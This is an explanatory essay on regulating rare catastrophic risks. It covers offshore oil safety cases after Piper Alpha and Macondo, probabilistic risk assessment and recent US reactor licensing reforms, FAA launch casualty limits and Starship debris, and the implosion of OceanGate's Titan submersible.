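Britain has had no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regulations took effect in 1993, but 33 years is a short record for such a rare event. The record is consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 9%, by the rule of three. If the regulations had changed nothing and the risk had stayed at one disaster in 20 years, roughly the rate before 1988, the chance of 33 years without one would still be about 18%.

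The best evidence for the regime may be a comparison with the United States, where regulators relied on prescriptive rules. The presidential commission on Macondo reported that between 2004 and 2009 offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. This is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases, partly because the European countries did not all have the same rules.

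### Macondo

In April 2010 BP was preparing to leave Macondo, an exploratory well under about 1,500 metres of water off Louisiana, until BP was ready to produce oil from it. On 20 April the cement at the bottom of the well failed to hold back oil and gas. The crew of the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem, then missed signs that the well was flowing. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed, did not seal the well. Eleven workers died. The well leaked for 87 days, and the government estimated that about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

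Companies had drilled tens of thousands of wells in the Gulf of Mexico, most of them in shallow water. Engineers could use this record to estimate how often a well might get out of control, but they could learn little from it about stopping a blowout a mile down, where only remotely operated vehicles could reach the equipment. Although drilling was a repeated hazard, containing a blowout at that depth was close to a novel venture. BP tried several methods that failed before it capped the Macondo well.

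The approval process treated exploration drilling in the Gulf as routine. American law normally requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, but an agency can exempt categories of activity that it expects to do no significant harm. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, had such a "categorical exclusion" for most exploration plans in the central and western Gulf. The exclusion was not supposed to cover relatively untested deep water or unusual technology. MMS still used it in 2009 to approve BP's plan for Macondo, relying on broader studies of the region instead of a detailed review of the well. BP's spill response plan for the Gulf listed walruses, which do not live there, among the animals at risk.

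The presidential commission's *Deep Water* (2011) traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, the cement supplier Halliburton and the rig owner Transocean. It blamed most of them on poor management and concluded that the failures cast doubt on the whole industry's safety culture. It also criticised MMS, which lacked expertise and had a financial interest in drilling because it collected the government's oil revenue. MMS rules neither required the pressure test that the crew misread nor explained how to interpret it. A separate investigation by MMS's successor and the Coast Guard (2011) identified the failed cement as the central cause and held BP ultimately responsible.

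The commission recommended something like the British safety case. The government broke up MMS, separating safety regulation from leasing and revenue, and restricted the use of the exclusion for deep-water wells. It also required a type of safety management programme that the industry had previously adopted voluntarily. Companies now have to analyse hazards, control changes and commission audits, but unlike in Britain, they don't need the regulator to accept the programme before they start.

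The United States also kept its detailed equipment rules. In 2016 the new regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), issued stricter requirements for blowout preventers and well monitoring. It relaxed some of them in 2019 and tightened several again in 2023. This mixture is easier to enforce than a purely outcome-based standard because an inspector can check a blowout preventer against a specification, but the specification can change with each administration.

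Outcome-based rules do not always prevent blowouts either. Australia had already adopted them when its Montara well blew out in August 2009 and leaked for ten weeks. The official inquiry found that the regulator had approved the operator's plans with too little scrutiny.

### Safety cases as paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case happened in aviation. In September 2006 the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Investigators thought fuel had probably reached a hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before.

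*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed this danger and was full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave put much of the blame on a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But the equipment for refuelling in flight was added later, in a hurry, for the Falklands War in 1982, so the long record did not prove that the modified aircraft was safe.

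In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases themselves encourage bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wants them to look for ways the system could cause harm. She adds that hardly anyone has tested whether safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

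Offshore managers had raised a milder version of the complaint in HSE's 1995 evaluation. Many thought the process was too bureaucratic, and one manager had to write separate safety cases for rigs of identical design. Companies often hired outside contractors to calculate the risks. More than a fifth of the workers surveyed believed that HSE wrote the safety cases, so they had evidently not learned much from them about the dangers on their own platforms.

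Defenders reply that these faults lie in how safety cases are applied. Risktec, a consultancy, acknowledges difficulties in applying them but sees no fundamental flaw in the concept. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep them, but proposed renaming them "risk cases", shortening them, and having the people who operate the equipment do more of the work. HSE argued that companies examine their own systems more carefully when they know a regulator will probe the result. One manager said the process had forced his company "to go back to first principles".

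HSE's reply is the strongest because it answers Leveson's objection directly. A company may be biased towards its own conclusion, but a competent opponent can look for flaws in its argument. The Nimrod case had no such opponent. The ministry both operated and regulated the aircraft, and Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser had not done its job properly. However, this defence makes the method depend on the regulator, whose challenge will be weak if it knows much less about the system than the company does.

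### When outcome-based standards fail

The general case for outcome-based standards is that operators know their own equipment best, can choose the cheapest way to make it safe and can adopt better methods without waiting for a new rule. Under a prescriptive rule, a company can also stop thinking about safety once it has complied. Critics answer that discretion can be abused. Woolfson, writing about the years after Piper Alpha, accused the oil industry of dismissing any specific target as "old-fashioned" so that it could decide for itself how to comply.

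In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that much of the enthusiasm for the approach rests on theory, and that its success depends on whether the regulator can define and measure the desired outcome. If the regulator measures only a proxy, companies may satisfy the proxy without achieving the outcome. *The Law of the Test* (2017), which he wrote with Jennifer Nash, describes an example from the 1990s, when makers of diesel truck engines programmed them to run cleanly under official emissions test conditions and pollute more on the motorway. Volkswagen later did much the same with cars.

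Offshore regulators face a harder version of this problem, since disasters are so rare that going without one is little evidence of safety. They have to judge plans and equipment, or count something more frequent and hope that it is related to the risk of disaster. A crew can become very good at preventing falls without getting any better at controlling a well, so injury counts are a tempting but unreliable measure of that risk. On the day of the blowout, BP and Transocean executives were visiting *Deepwater Horizon*, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss a day's work.

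American companies have had to report offshore injuries to the regulator since 2010, and BSEE (2025) notes that offshore injury rates stayed below those of the wider US oil and gas industry until 2020. These rates measure a real danger to workers, but they would have looked reassuring before the Macondo blowout too. Britain's accident record can also look reassuring. Its offshore installations had no fatal accidents in 2024, but HSE's inspectors rated 30% of the topics they assessed as poor or worse, according to a summary by Astutis, a training company.

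## Licensing new reactor designs

Power companies have run nuclear reactors for well over 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), and only a handful of cores have melted. The worst of these accidents, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, each drove more than 100,000 people from their homes. Core melts are too rare to give a precise failure rate even for familiar reactors, and too destructive for a regulator to wait for more of them. A new design cooled by helium or liquid sodium has hardly any record, so engineers try to calculate how often its core would melt.

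### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers call this calculation *probabilistic risk assessment*, or PRA. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors in the United States, has used it since the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts first choose an outcome to prevent, usually damage to the fuel in the core. They list the *initiating events* that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each happens. They then draw an *event tree* to trace what follows if each safeguard works or fails.

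Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so it still needs cooling. To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose a reactor loses its main water supply once every ten years. A steam-driven pump should take over, with electric pumps as backup. If all of these fail, the crew can lower the pressure in the reactor so that weaker pumps can push water in.

| What goes wrong | Chance of failure | How often an accident gets this far |
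|---|---|---|
| The main water supply stops | – | Once in 10 years |
| The steam-driven pump fails | 1 in 50 | Once in 500 years |
| The electric pumps fail | 1 in 100 | Once in 50,000 years |
| The last resort fails, and the core overheats | 1 in 20 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The frequency of core damage from this event is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one in a million per year. If any safeguard works, that branch of the tree ends without core damage. Analysts repeat this calculation for other initiating events, from pipe breaks to earthquakes, and add the results to get the reactor's total *core damage frequency*.

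Analysts estimate each safeguard's chance of failure with a *fault tree*, which breaks the safeguard into the things that can go wrong. For an electric pump, these include the motor, a valve, the power supply and a mechanic who might leave the valve shut. Like leaks on oil platforms, these small failures happen often enough for analysts to count them, but other numbers depend more on judgement. In a teaching example from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that often criticises nuclear regulation, the analyst gives one pump a 5% chance of saving the core, although nobody designed it for that job.

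As with airliners, a shared cause of failure can make the calculated frequency much too low. If half of the electric pumps' failures come from a power cut that also stops the weaker pumps, the frequency becomes 0.1 × 0.02 × (0.005 + 0.005 × 0.05), or about one in 95,000 per year, ten times higher.

A Level 1 assessment stops at core damage. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material would escape, and Level 3 estimates the harm to health and the economy, which depends on variable conditions such as the wind. The NRC says that Level 1 results have relatively small uncertainties because engineers understand the protective systems well. This is reasonable for a type of reactor that has run for decades, but a new design may use pumps, coolants and fuels with no such history. The NRC can respond by requiring wider safety margins and more layers of protection, or by asking for research and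 data that narrow the uncertainty.

### Predicted and observed core melts

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the predictions with the record. It used a rate of one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years, a cautious figure for reactors cooled by ordinary water, which implies about one event in the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years that the world had accumulated. There had been three to five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl, and either one or three at Fukushima, depending on whether its three melted cores are counted separately.

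| What counts | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every melted core worldwide | 5 | 10,000–15,000 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 3,000 |
| Every accident worldwide | 3 | 10,000–15,000 | 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 5,000 |
| US power reactors cooled by ordinary water | 1 | About 4,000 (100 reactors for 40 years) | 1 in 4,000 |
| A new design | 0 | 0 | None |

The apparently large gap is based on very few events. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would be between 8% and 19%. Bad luck is a much less plausible explanation if all five melted cores are counted separately, but one tsunami caused three of the melts, so those three were not independent. About 400 reactors have run since 2012 without another core melt, which has narrowed the gap. A rate of one in 100,000 is much harder to reconcile with the record, because the chance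 of three accidents by 2012 would then have been at most about one in 2,000.

The American record alone is even less conclusive. One core melt in 4,000 reactor-years is statistically compatible with any true rate from about one in 700 reactor-years to one in 160,000.

The answer also depends on which reactors count as comparable. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that used graphite, so an analyst assessing a water-cooled American plant could reasonably leave it out. That leaves two accidents worldwide, close to the prediction. The same analyst might leave out Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled plant near Detroit where some of the fuel melted in 1966, but somebody assessing a new sodium-cooled reactor should include it. Defenders of today's plants are probably right that operators fixed many weaknesses after each accident and that the old rate therefore overstates the present risk. But an analyst who discounts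 every accident once its cause has been fixed will always end up with no accidents to count.

After the Fukushima accident, critics complained that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) gave much lower accident rates than simple statistics did, and that it had failed to predict the accident. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how an NRC commissioner set up a project to answer them. He thought that the first complaint relied on an oversimplified analysis and that the second misunderstood what such models are for. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, supports the critics and reports that almost all earlier studies found that PRA dramatically understates the risk. It also notes that some experts think each reactor is too unusual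 for anyone to assign it a risk.

The statistics are too thin to decide this dispute, but there is a more specific reason for concern. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that the models assume that initiating events arrive independently of the state of the reactor's protections. At Fukushima an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. A model can include such a link if somebody thinks of it, which is harder for a reactor that nobody has run. (Physicists met a similar problem with particle colliders, where the chance of an error in the calculation can exceed the risk it predicts.)

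### Getting a licence

A company that wants to build a commercial reactor in the United States must first persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the reactor will be safe. Under the older rules, it can apply for permission to build and later for permission to operate, or seek both in one licence. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the NRC largely tailored both routes to large water-cooled reactors. A company with a molten-salt or gas-cooled design may therefore need many exemptions from rules written for equipment it doesn't use.

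The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and its reviews can take years even for a fairly familiar technology. The American company NuScale applied for approval of a small water-cooled reactor at the end of 2016 and received it in early 2023. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing the application, and the approval covered only the design, not permission to build a plant. Huber's complaint that screening favours large applicants applies here.

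President Trump made a broader case against the NRC in a May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks while overlooking the pollution from other energy sources.

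Like Huber, the order rightly compares a new technology with what it would replace, but its figures do not show that licensing was the main obstacle. According to the order, the NRC authorised more reactors than companies brought into operation, so something else must have stopped the rest. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which supports faster testing, describes how the builders of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia repeatedly had to stop work to solve problems they discovered during construction.

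It is just as hard to show how much the long reviews improve safety. The NRC says that plants have used probabilistic risk assessment to find and correct subtle weaknesses. That is a good reason to do the analysis, but it does not show that a review must take six years or that a shorter one would miss the same weaknesses.

### The new rules

The executive order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and caps the hourly fees the agency can recover. It also makes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" part of the NRC's mission. Britain and the United States took the opposite approach to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha and Macondo disasters, giving safety to a separate regulator.

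In 2019, Congress asked the NRC for licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor. The resulting rules, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, 2026). They are optional and less prescriptive than the older routes (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). A company can use its own risk analysis to help determine which safety and security measures its design needs. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and think application costs could fall by half (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026).

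This approach sensibly avoids forcing a helium-cooled reactor to meet rules about water. However, it relies most heavily on risk analysis for the designs with the least operating experience to support it. How well Part 53 works will therefore depend on how much margin the NRC demands when the risk estimates are weak, and on whether it has staff who can challenge them. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*.

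The NRC has also begun rewriting most of its other regulations. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation. The agency is reconsidering the principle that companies should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which is related to Britain's ALARP. The executive order rejects the scientific model behind that principle, in which any dose of radiation does some harm. According to Fortune (2026), NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters that the exposure limits for workers and the public are not changing.

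In November 2026 the NRC set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. It also published a rule limiting its independent safety committee to reviews required by law and to "novel or noteworthy" issues. Under the rule, the committee could no longer propose new regulations and expect an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule is due to take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. Concentrating scarce experts on unfamiliar designs makes sense as long as someone recognises which features are unfamiliar. That recognition can fail, as it did when Boeing treated MCAS as a modest change to a proven aircraft.

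### The pilot reactors

American law also lets the Department of Energy authorise reactors for research and demonstration without an NRC licence. A second executive order of May 2025 directed the department to use this power for a pilot programme of privately built test reactors. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies, which pay all their own costs. Each company must submit a preliminary and then a final safety analysis and pass a readiness review before starting a reactor.

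The department rewrote its safety and security rules for the programme, cutting about 750 pages, or two-thirds of the total. It showed the new rules to the companies but not to the public, which learned of them from a news report in January 2026, according to Michigan Public's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The department published the rules the following month and said they maintained its safety and security standards. It also exempted the reactors from environmental reviews.

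The target was for at least three reactors to reach *criticality*, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026. POWER's *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) reports that four did.

| Reactor | Site | Criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Valar Atomics' Ward 250 | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab | 18 June |
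| Deployable Energy's Unity | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
| Aalo Atomics' Critical Test Reactor | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that it had surpassed the president's request, but whether it did depends on the wording. Its stated goal was at least three reactors *outside* the national laboratories, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026), and only Ward 250 met that description in time. Unity also belonged to a related scheme rather than the pilot programme. Oklo's Groves-1, in Texas, started in August. By late November, seven new small reactor designs had reached criticality that year, two of them at a federal test centre in Nevada, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026).

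In Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the race "essentially an exercise in public relations". He thinks the department has discarded decades of safety lessons, and worries that weaker standards for security and environmental monitoring will also apply to reactors used outside the test sites. One of the companies, Radiant, plans to make about 50 a year. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer at a company outside the programme, welcomed the chance to build small reactors and find out whether they have a market after 40 years of talk.

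Breakthrough Journal makes the best case for the programme. Aircraft makers build prototypes before they finalise a design, but reactor companies have often made their first customer's plant the first real test. Large reactors cost too much to build only as experiments, whereas testing a small one can reveal an awkward part or a bad procedure before anybody depends on the reactor. A small reactor also limits the harm the worst accident could do. Ward 250's initial test power is 100 kilowatts of heat, about 1/30,000 of what a large power reactor produces, so far less radioactive material builds up in its fuel.

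These are good reasons to build prototypes, but they do not explain why the department had to write the rules in private or cut so many of them. The prototypes also provide little evidence about the safety of a working power plant. All four reactors first reached criticality at almost no power, which tests the physics of the core but barely tests the cooling. Even if the four had shared one design, four successful starts would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% per start. Antares has already dismantled Mark-0 to make room for a successor that it plans to run at full power for six months in 2027.

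Evidence from these tests can now count towards a commercial licence. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets companies use earlier approvals from the Department of Energy or the military to support their applications. Opponents feared the rule would bypass independent civilian review, partly because some military data may be secret. The NRC replied that it will still review every application itself and that its safety requirements have not changed. A company could reasonably use a zero-power test to confirm its model of the chain reaction, but it would need other evidence that the core stays cool when the pumps stop.

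## Commercial spaceflight and the Titan submersible

A test reactor can be small and be built far from any town, but a rocket bound for orbit has to fly over sea lanes, islands and air routes, and new rockets often fail. The FAA also licenses commercial launches. To get a licence, a company mainly has to show that a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the rocket. Unlike an airliner's certificate, the licence does not certify that the vehicle is safe for the people inside.

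The American company OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* with even less approval. No government or independent inspector had certified its submersible, Titan, when it imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board. Like a rocket's passengers, but unlike people under its path, they had agreed to take a risk.

### The limit on expected casualties

A company may launch only if it meets the limits in *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

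| Who or what is at risk | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole, outside aircraft | 0.0001 expected casualties |
| Workers at neighbouring sites, as a group | 0.0002 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty |
| Any one neighbouring worker | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| Aircraft | 1 in a million chance of a hit by dangerous debris |

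A casualty is a death or a serious injury, so the limit for the public allows one casualty in 10,000 launches on average. To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a rocket has a 10% chance of breaking up on one stretch of its route. If it does, there is a 1% chance that the wreckage will land on an island instead of in the sea. The pieces would hurt anyone within a total area of 0.002 square kilometres, and the island has 50 people per square kilometre, so wreckage landing there would hurt 0.1 people on average. The expected number of casualties is:

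0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

The company has to add up the results for the whole route and every foreseeable failure. Here a single stretch of the route uses the entire allowance, so the company would need a safer route or a more reliable rocket.

The 10% is the hardest number to justify for a new rocket. If the true chance of a break-up were 60%, the expected casualties would be six times the limit. A separate requirement avoids this problem by assuming that the failure has happened. No foreseeable failure may cause more than 0.001 expected casualties in areas outside the company's control, unless the company has a system for ending a dangerous flight or can demonstrate enough reliability. In the example, a break-up would cause 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 expected casualties, just within the limit. This is a better test for a novel venture because it does not depend on the failure rate, although analysts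 must still predict where the pieces will fall.

The limits apply to each launch, so the total risk can grow with traffic. The FAA expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026). Re-entries have the same limit for the public, so if every flight carried the maximum allowed risk, there would be about one casualty a year.

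The company must also be able to pay for damage to other people, usually through insurance, up to a "maximum probable loss" that the FAA calculates. The government covers claims above that amount, up to a much higher ceiling. SpaceNews reports that Congress has extended this cover to September 2028. Companies therefore pay for ordinary accidents, but taxpayers bear much of the cost of a very large one. How to divide these costs also matters in proposals to make AI developers carry insurance.

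In 2026 the FAA proposed several changes to launch licensing, but it announced no increase in the casualty limits. In July it proposed letting itself waive some environmental requirements. Environmental groups and aviation safety advocates oppose that proposal, according to FLYING. Five proposals in October mostly concerned paperwork and technical analysis. The FAA said that six changes to one licence had taken its staff 10,747 hours in one year, so there is a reasonable case for simplifying the process.

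Three more proposals, issued in November, have more to do with safety. They would change when a company must end a flight and would let it switch off its abort system during parts of a mission, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. In *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), the law firm Wiley gives 9 December as the deadline for comments and expects a larger overhaul in 2027.

### Starship

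SpaceX develops its Starship rocket by flying prototypes, finding out what fails and changing the design. It wants Starship to carry people to the Moon and Mars, but nobody is on board during the tests. This method is close to the trial and error that Wildavsky recommended, since a failure destroys equipment and gives engineers data for the next attempt. However, the test flights pass over people who have no part in the experiment.

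In 2022 the FAA predicted that up to five Starship launches a year from Texas would have a "minor or minimal" effect on air traffic. *We're too close to the debris* (2026), an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that three of the five launches in 2025 ended in explosions at unexpected points, and two of these dropped burning debris over busy air routes. Controllers had to close airspace with little or no warning. One airliner with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and crossed a debris zone to reach an airport. The closures extended as far north as Orlando, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship labeling failed booster landing as ‘mishap’*.

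The FAA did not suspend or revoke the licence, and it let SpaceX fly more prototypes through the same airspace. The world's largest pilots' union warned that debris could destroy an airliner and kill everyone on it. The FAA told ProPublica that a catastrophe is "extremely improbable" because it limits the number of aircraft exposed.

Outsiders cannot easily check this. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) drew on a heavily redacted accident report and found that the FAA has refused to release information showing where the debris fell. SpaceX had used holidaymakers' videos to help track the debris from one explosion. An absence of injuries would not show that the risk was within the public limit either. If the true risk were a hundred times that limit, or about one chance in 100 of a casualty per launch, fifteen launches would still have an 86% chance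 of hurting nobody.

SpaceX learns from its failures, but each redesign makes some of the old experience less relevant. By 2026 the booster, which lifts Starship through the first minutes of flight, had given little trouble since the earliest tests and had returned to the launch tower several times. In May SpaceX flew a heavily redesigned version. After the booster separated, several of its engines failed to restart and it hit the Gulf of Mexico hard. The debris fell inside the planned hazard area and no aircraft had to divert, according to OKDIARIO's *SpaceX’s Raptor 3 was meant to fix Starship’s reliability problem*, so the public was better protected than in 2025.

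The FAA grounded Starship until SpaceX had investigated the mishap. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) explains that SpaceX leads such investigations, while the FAA oversees them and must approve the final report and any corrections. SpaceX knows the rocket best but, like Boeing's engineers, has a stake in the findings.

On Starship's fifteenth flight, on 13 November 2026, the booster exploded on splashdown (Barker, 2026, *SpaceX Starship blasts off from Texas as Super Heavy rocket explodes*). Mexican agencies later collected about two kilograms of possible Starship debris from a beach, though some of it may have come from other flights (Jspace News, 2026, *Mexico collects possible Starship debris at Playa Bagdad*). SpaceX wants to launch Starship as many as 120 times a year from Florida. At that rate, there would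 soon be enough launches to measure how often it fails, but many more people would live or fly under its path in the meantime.

### The learning period

Since 2004, Congress has barred the FAA from writing most rules to protect people inside commercial spacecraft. The industry calls this the "learning period", because it is supposed to give companies time to gain experience before the government regulates them. The FAA can still set requirements for crew qualifications and life support, and it can act against a design or practice that has already killed or seriously injured someone on board, or nearly done so. In Huber's terms, Congress requires screening to protect the public but allows only weak standard-setting to protect passengers.

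Passengers on commercial spaceflights must give informed consent. The company has to tell them in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the spacecraft.

The bar was originally due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. It now ends on 1 January 2028, which the FAA's *Human Space Flight* confirms.

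Payload's *Space Travel Needs More Time to Take Off, Companies Argue* reports that SpaceX, Blue Origin and Virgin Galactic all asked for more time in 2023. Industry groups wanted the bar to last until companies had shared more safety knowledge and made more progress on voluntary standards. Their argument has some merit, because a detailed rule written for one company's vehicle might not suit another's. One may carry passengers in a capsule on top of a rocket, and another in a winged craft released from an aeroplane.

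The case against extending the bar is that experience may accumulate too slowly to justify waiting. Even 100 flights without a passenger's death would be consistent with a death rate of up to 3% per flight. Meanwhile, companies settle on designs that would be expensive to change if later rules required it, which is Collingridge's dilemma. In 2023 the FAA expected to need about five years to publish a final rule once the bar ended. If it still needs that long, the rule will not be published until about 2033. The industry's argument is also stronger against prescriptive rules than against safety cases.

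The only fatal accident among these vehicles happened in 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight, killing one of its two pilots and injuring the other. The co-pilot had unlocked the craft's movable tail too early, and nothing in the design stopped that single mistake from destroying it. As with the Boeing 737 MAX, the engineers had relied too heavily on the crew to act correctly.

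By May 2025 no passenger, government astronaut or member of the public had died on a commercial human spaceflight, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). This is accurate, but it leaves out a test pilot who died. Test pilots usually understand a vehicle's dangers much better than its passengers do, but their deaths are still evidence of the risks passengers will face.

### How Titan failed

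Besides Titan, only nine submersibles in use could carry people down 4,000 metres, deep enough to reach the *Titanic*. Water pressure at the wreck is almost 380 times the air pressure at the surface. All nine followed a military standard or the rules of a *classification society*, an independent organisation that checks a vessel's design, watches critical tests and inspects it regularly. None was a passenger vessel. These figures come from *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

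OceanGate originally planned to have Titan classified, but dropped the plan in 2018. A former director of engineering said that its chief executive, Stockton Rush, thought the process would take too long and that he was under pressure to raise money. Rush told a worried colleague from another company that classification was "too expensive" and "not doable". Dozens of people in the industry signed a letter that year warning that OceanGate's experimental approach could end in catastrophe. They never formally sent it, but Rush received a copy.

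OceanGate argued publicly that classification does not ensure safety, because an annual inspection cannot show whether a crew follows its procedures on every dive. This is a reason to supervise the crew as well, but it does not explain why nobody independent should check the hull. Classification was harder for OceanGate than for most applicants because there was no recognised standard for a submersible hull made of carbon fibre, as OceanGate's was. But classification societies have a process for assessing new technology.

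OceanGate's tests should have made it doubt its calculations. Its first analysis predicted that the hull would implode at about 13,200 metres, but a one-third-scale model imploded at about 4,200. In 2019 people on board the first full-size Titan heard cracking sounds, and an employee later found a crack. OceanGate scrapped that hull and designed another. The second analysis predicted an implosion at about 7,500 metres, but one model imploded at 2,800 and OceanGate stopped testing another at 2,500 because it was about to fail.

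OceanGate then changed the manufacturing method, built a full-size hull and tested it at a pressure equivalent to 4,200 metres, only 9% deeper than the *Titanic* wreck at about 3,840 metres. The company had originally wanted a safety factor of 2.25, meaning that the hull should fail only at 2.25 times its greatest operating depth, or 8,640 metres for a dive to the *Titanic*. One successful test also showed little about how the hull would change over many dives.

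OceanGate fitted sensors to detect that change by picking up the sound of cracking and measuring how much the hull deformed. The company assumed the hull would deteriorate gradually, so the sensors would give enough warning to retire it. On 15 July 2022, as Titan was coming up from its eightieth numbered dive, passengers heard a loud bang. Staff told them the hull had shifted in its metal frame. Rush looked at the sensor data and said, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

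Titan dived three more times that month. The NTSB later found evidence of damage in data OceanGate already had. The company had plotted the hull's deformation against time, but investigators plotted it against depth. Before the bang, the hull had deformed in proportion to depth. Afterwards, some sensors showed a different pattern near the surface, which suggested that layers of the carbon fibre had separated. The data could have prevented the disaster, but nobody at OceanGate analysed it properly.

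OceanGate then left Titan in an outdoor car park for part of a Canadian winter, when water in the hull could have frozen and expanded. In 2023 it towed the submersible about 2,900 nautical miles on a floating platform instead of carrying it on a ship. The NTSB could not tell which of these events, if either, weakened the hull further. On 18 June Titan imploded at a depth of 3,363 metres.

*Titan* had reached the *Titanic* 13 times before its fatal dive. If each of those dives had carried the same risk, 13 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 21% per dive. But the risk was rising because the hull was getting weaker. Anyone who took each successful dive as further proof of the hull's strength would have become more confident while the danger increased.

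### The employees who objected

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, warned the company about the first hull in January 2018, more than five years before the disaster. His report to Rush and other managers described visible separation between layers of carbon fibre and tiny holes in the material. Rush replied that Lochridge evidently had little confidence in the engineering, and OceanGate dismissed him within days.

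Lochridge complained to OSHA, the workplace safety agency. OceanGate sued him, claiming among other things that he had broken a confidentiality agreement, and he dropped the complaint. Neither the OSHA investigator nor the local Coast Guard officer could later remember any contact between their agencies about OceanGate. The Coast Guard concluded that OSHA had not followed up on the complaint properly, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan* (2025).

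After the crack appeared in 2019, the first director of engineering objected too. He refused to approve that summer's expedition to the *Titanic*, and OceanGate dismissed him soon afterwards. The Coast Guard found in its 2025 report that OceanGate used dismissals and the threat of them to discourage staff from raising safety concerns, according to CBS News' *Titan submersible owner OceanGate used "intimidation tactics" to avoid scrutiny before implosion*. OceanGate's staff had to take their concerns to the man who wanted to keep diving, whereas airline pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA.

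### The legal gap

Since December 1993, American law has treated any submersible under 100 gross tons that carries at least one paying passenger as a small passenger vessel, which must meet federal safety rules. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists" and gave them small jobs, such as cleaning the submersible. It leased Titan to an affiliate in the Bahamas and dived far outside American waters. It did not register Titan in any US state, and no country inspected the submersible.

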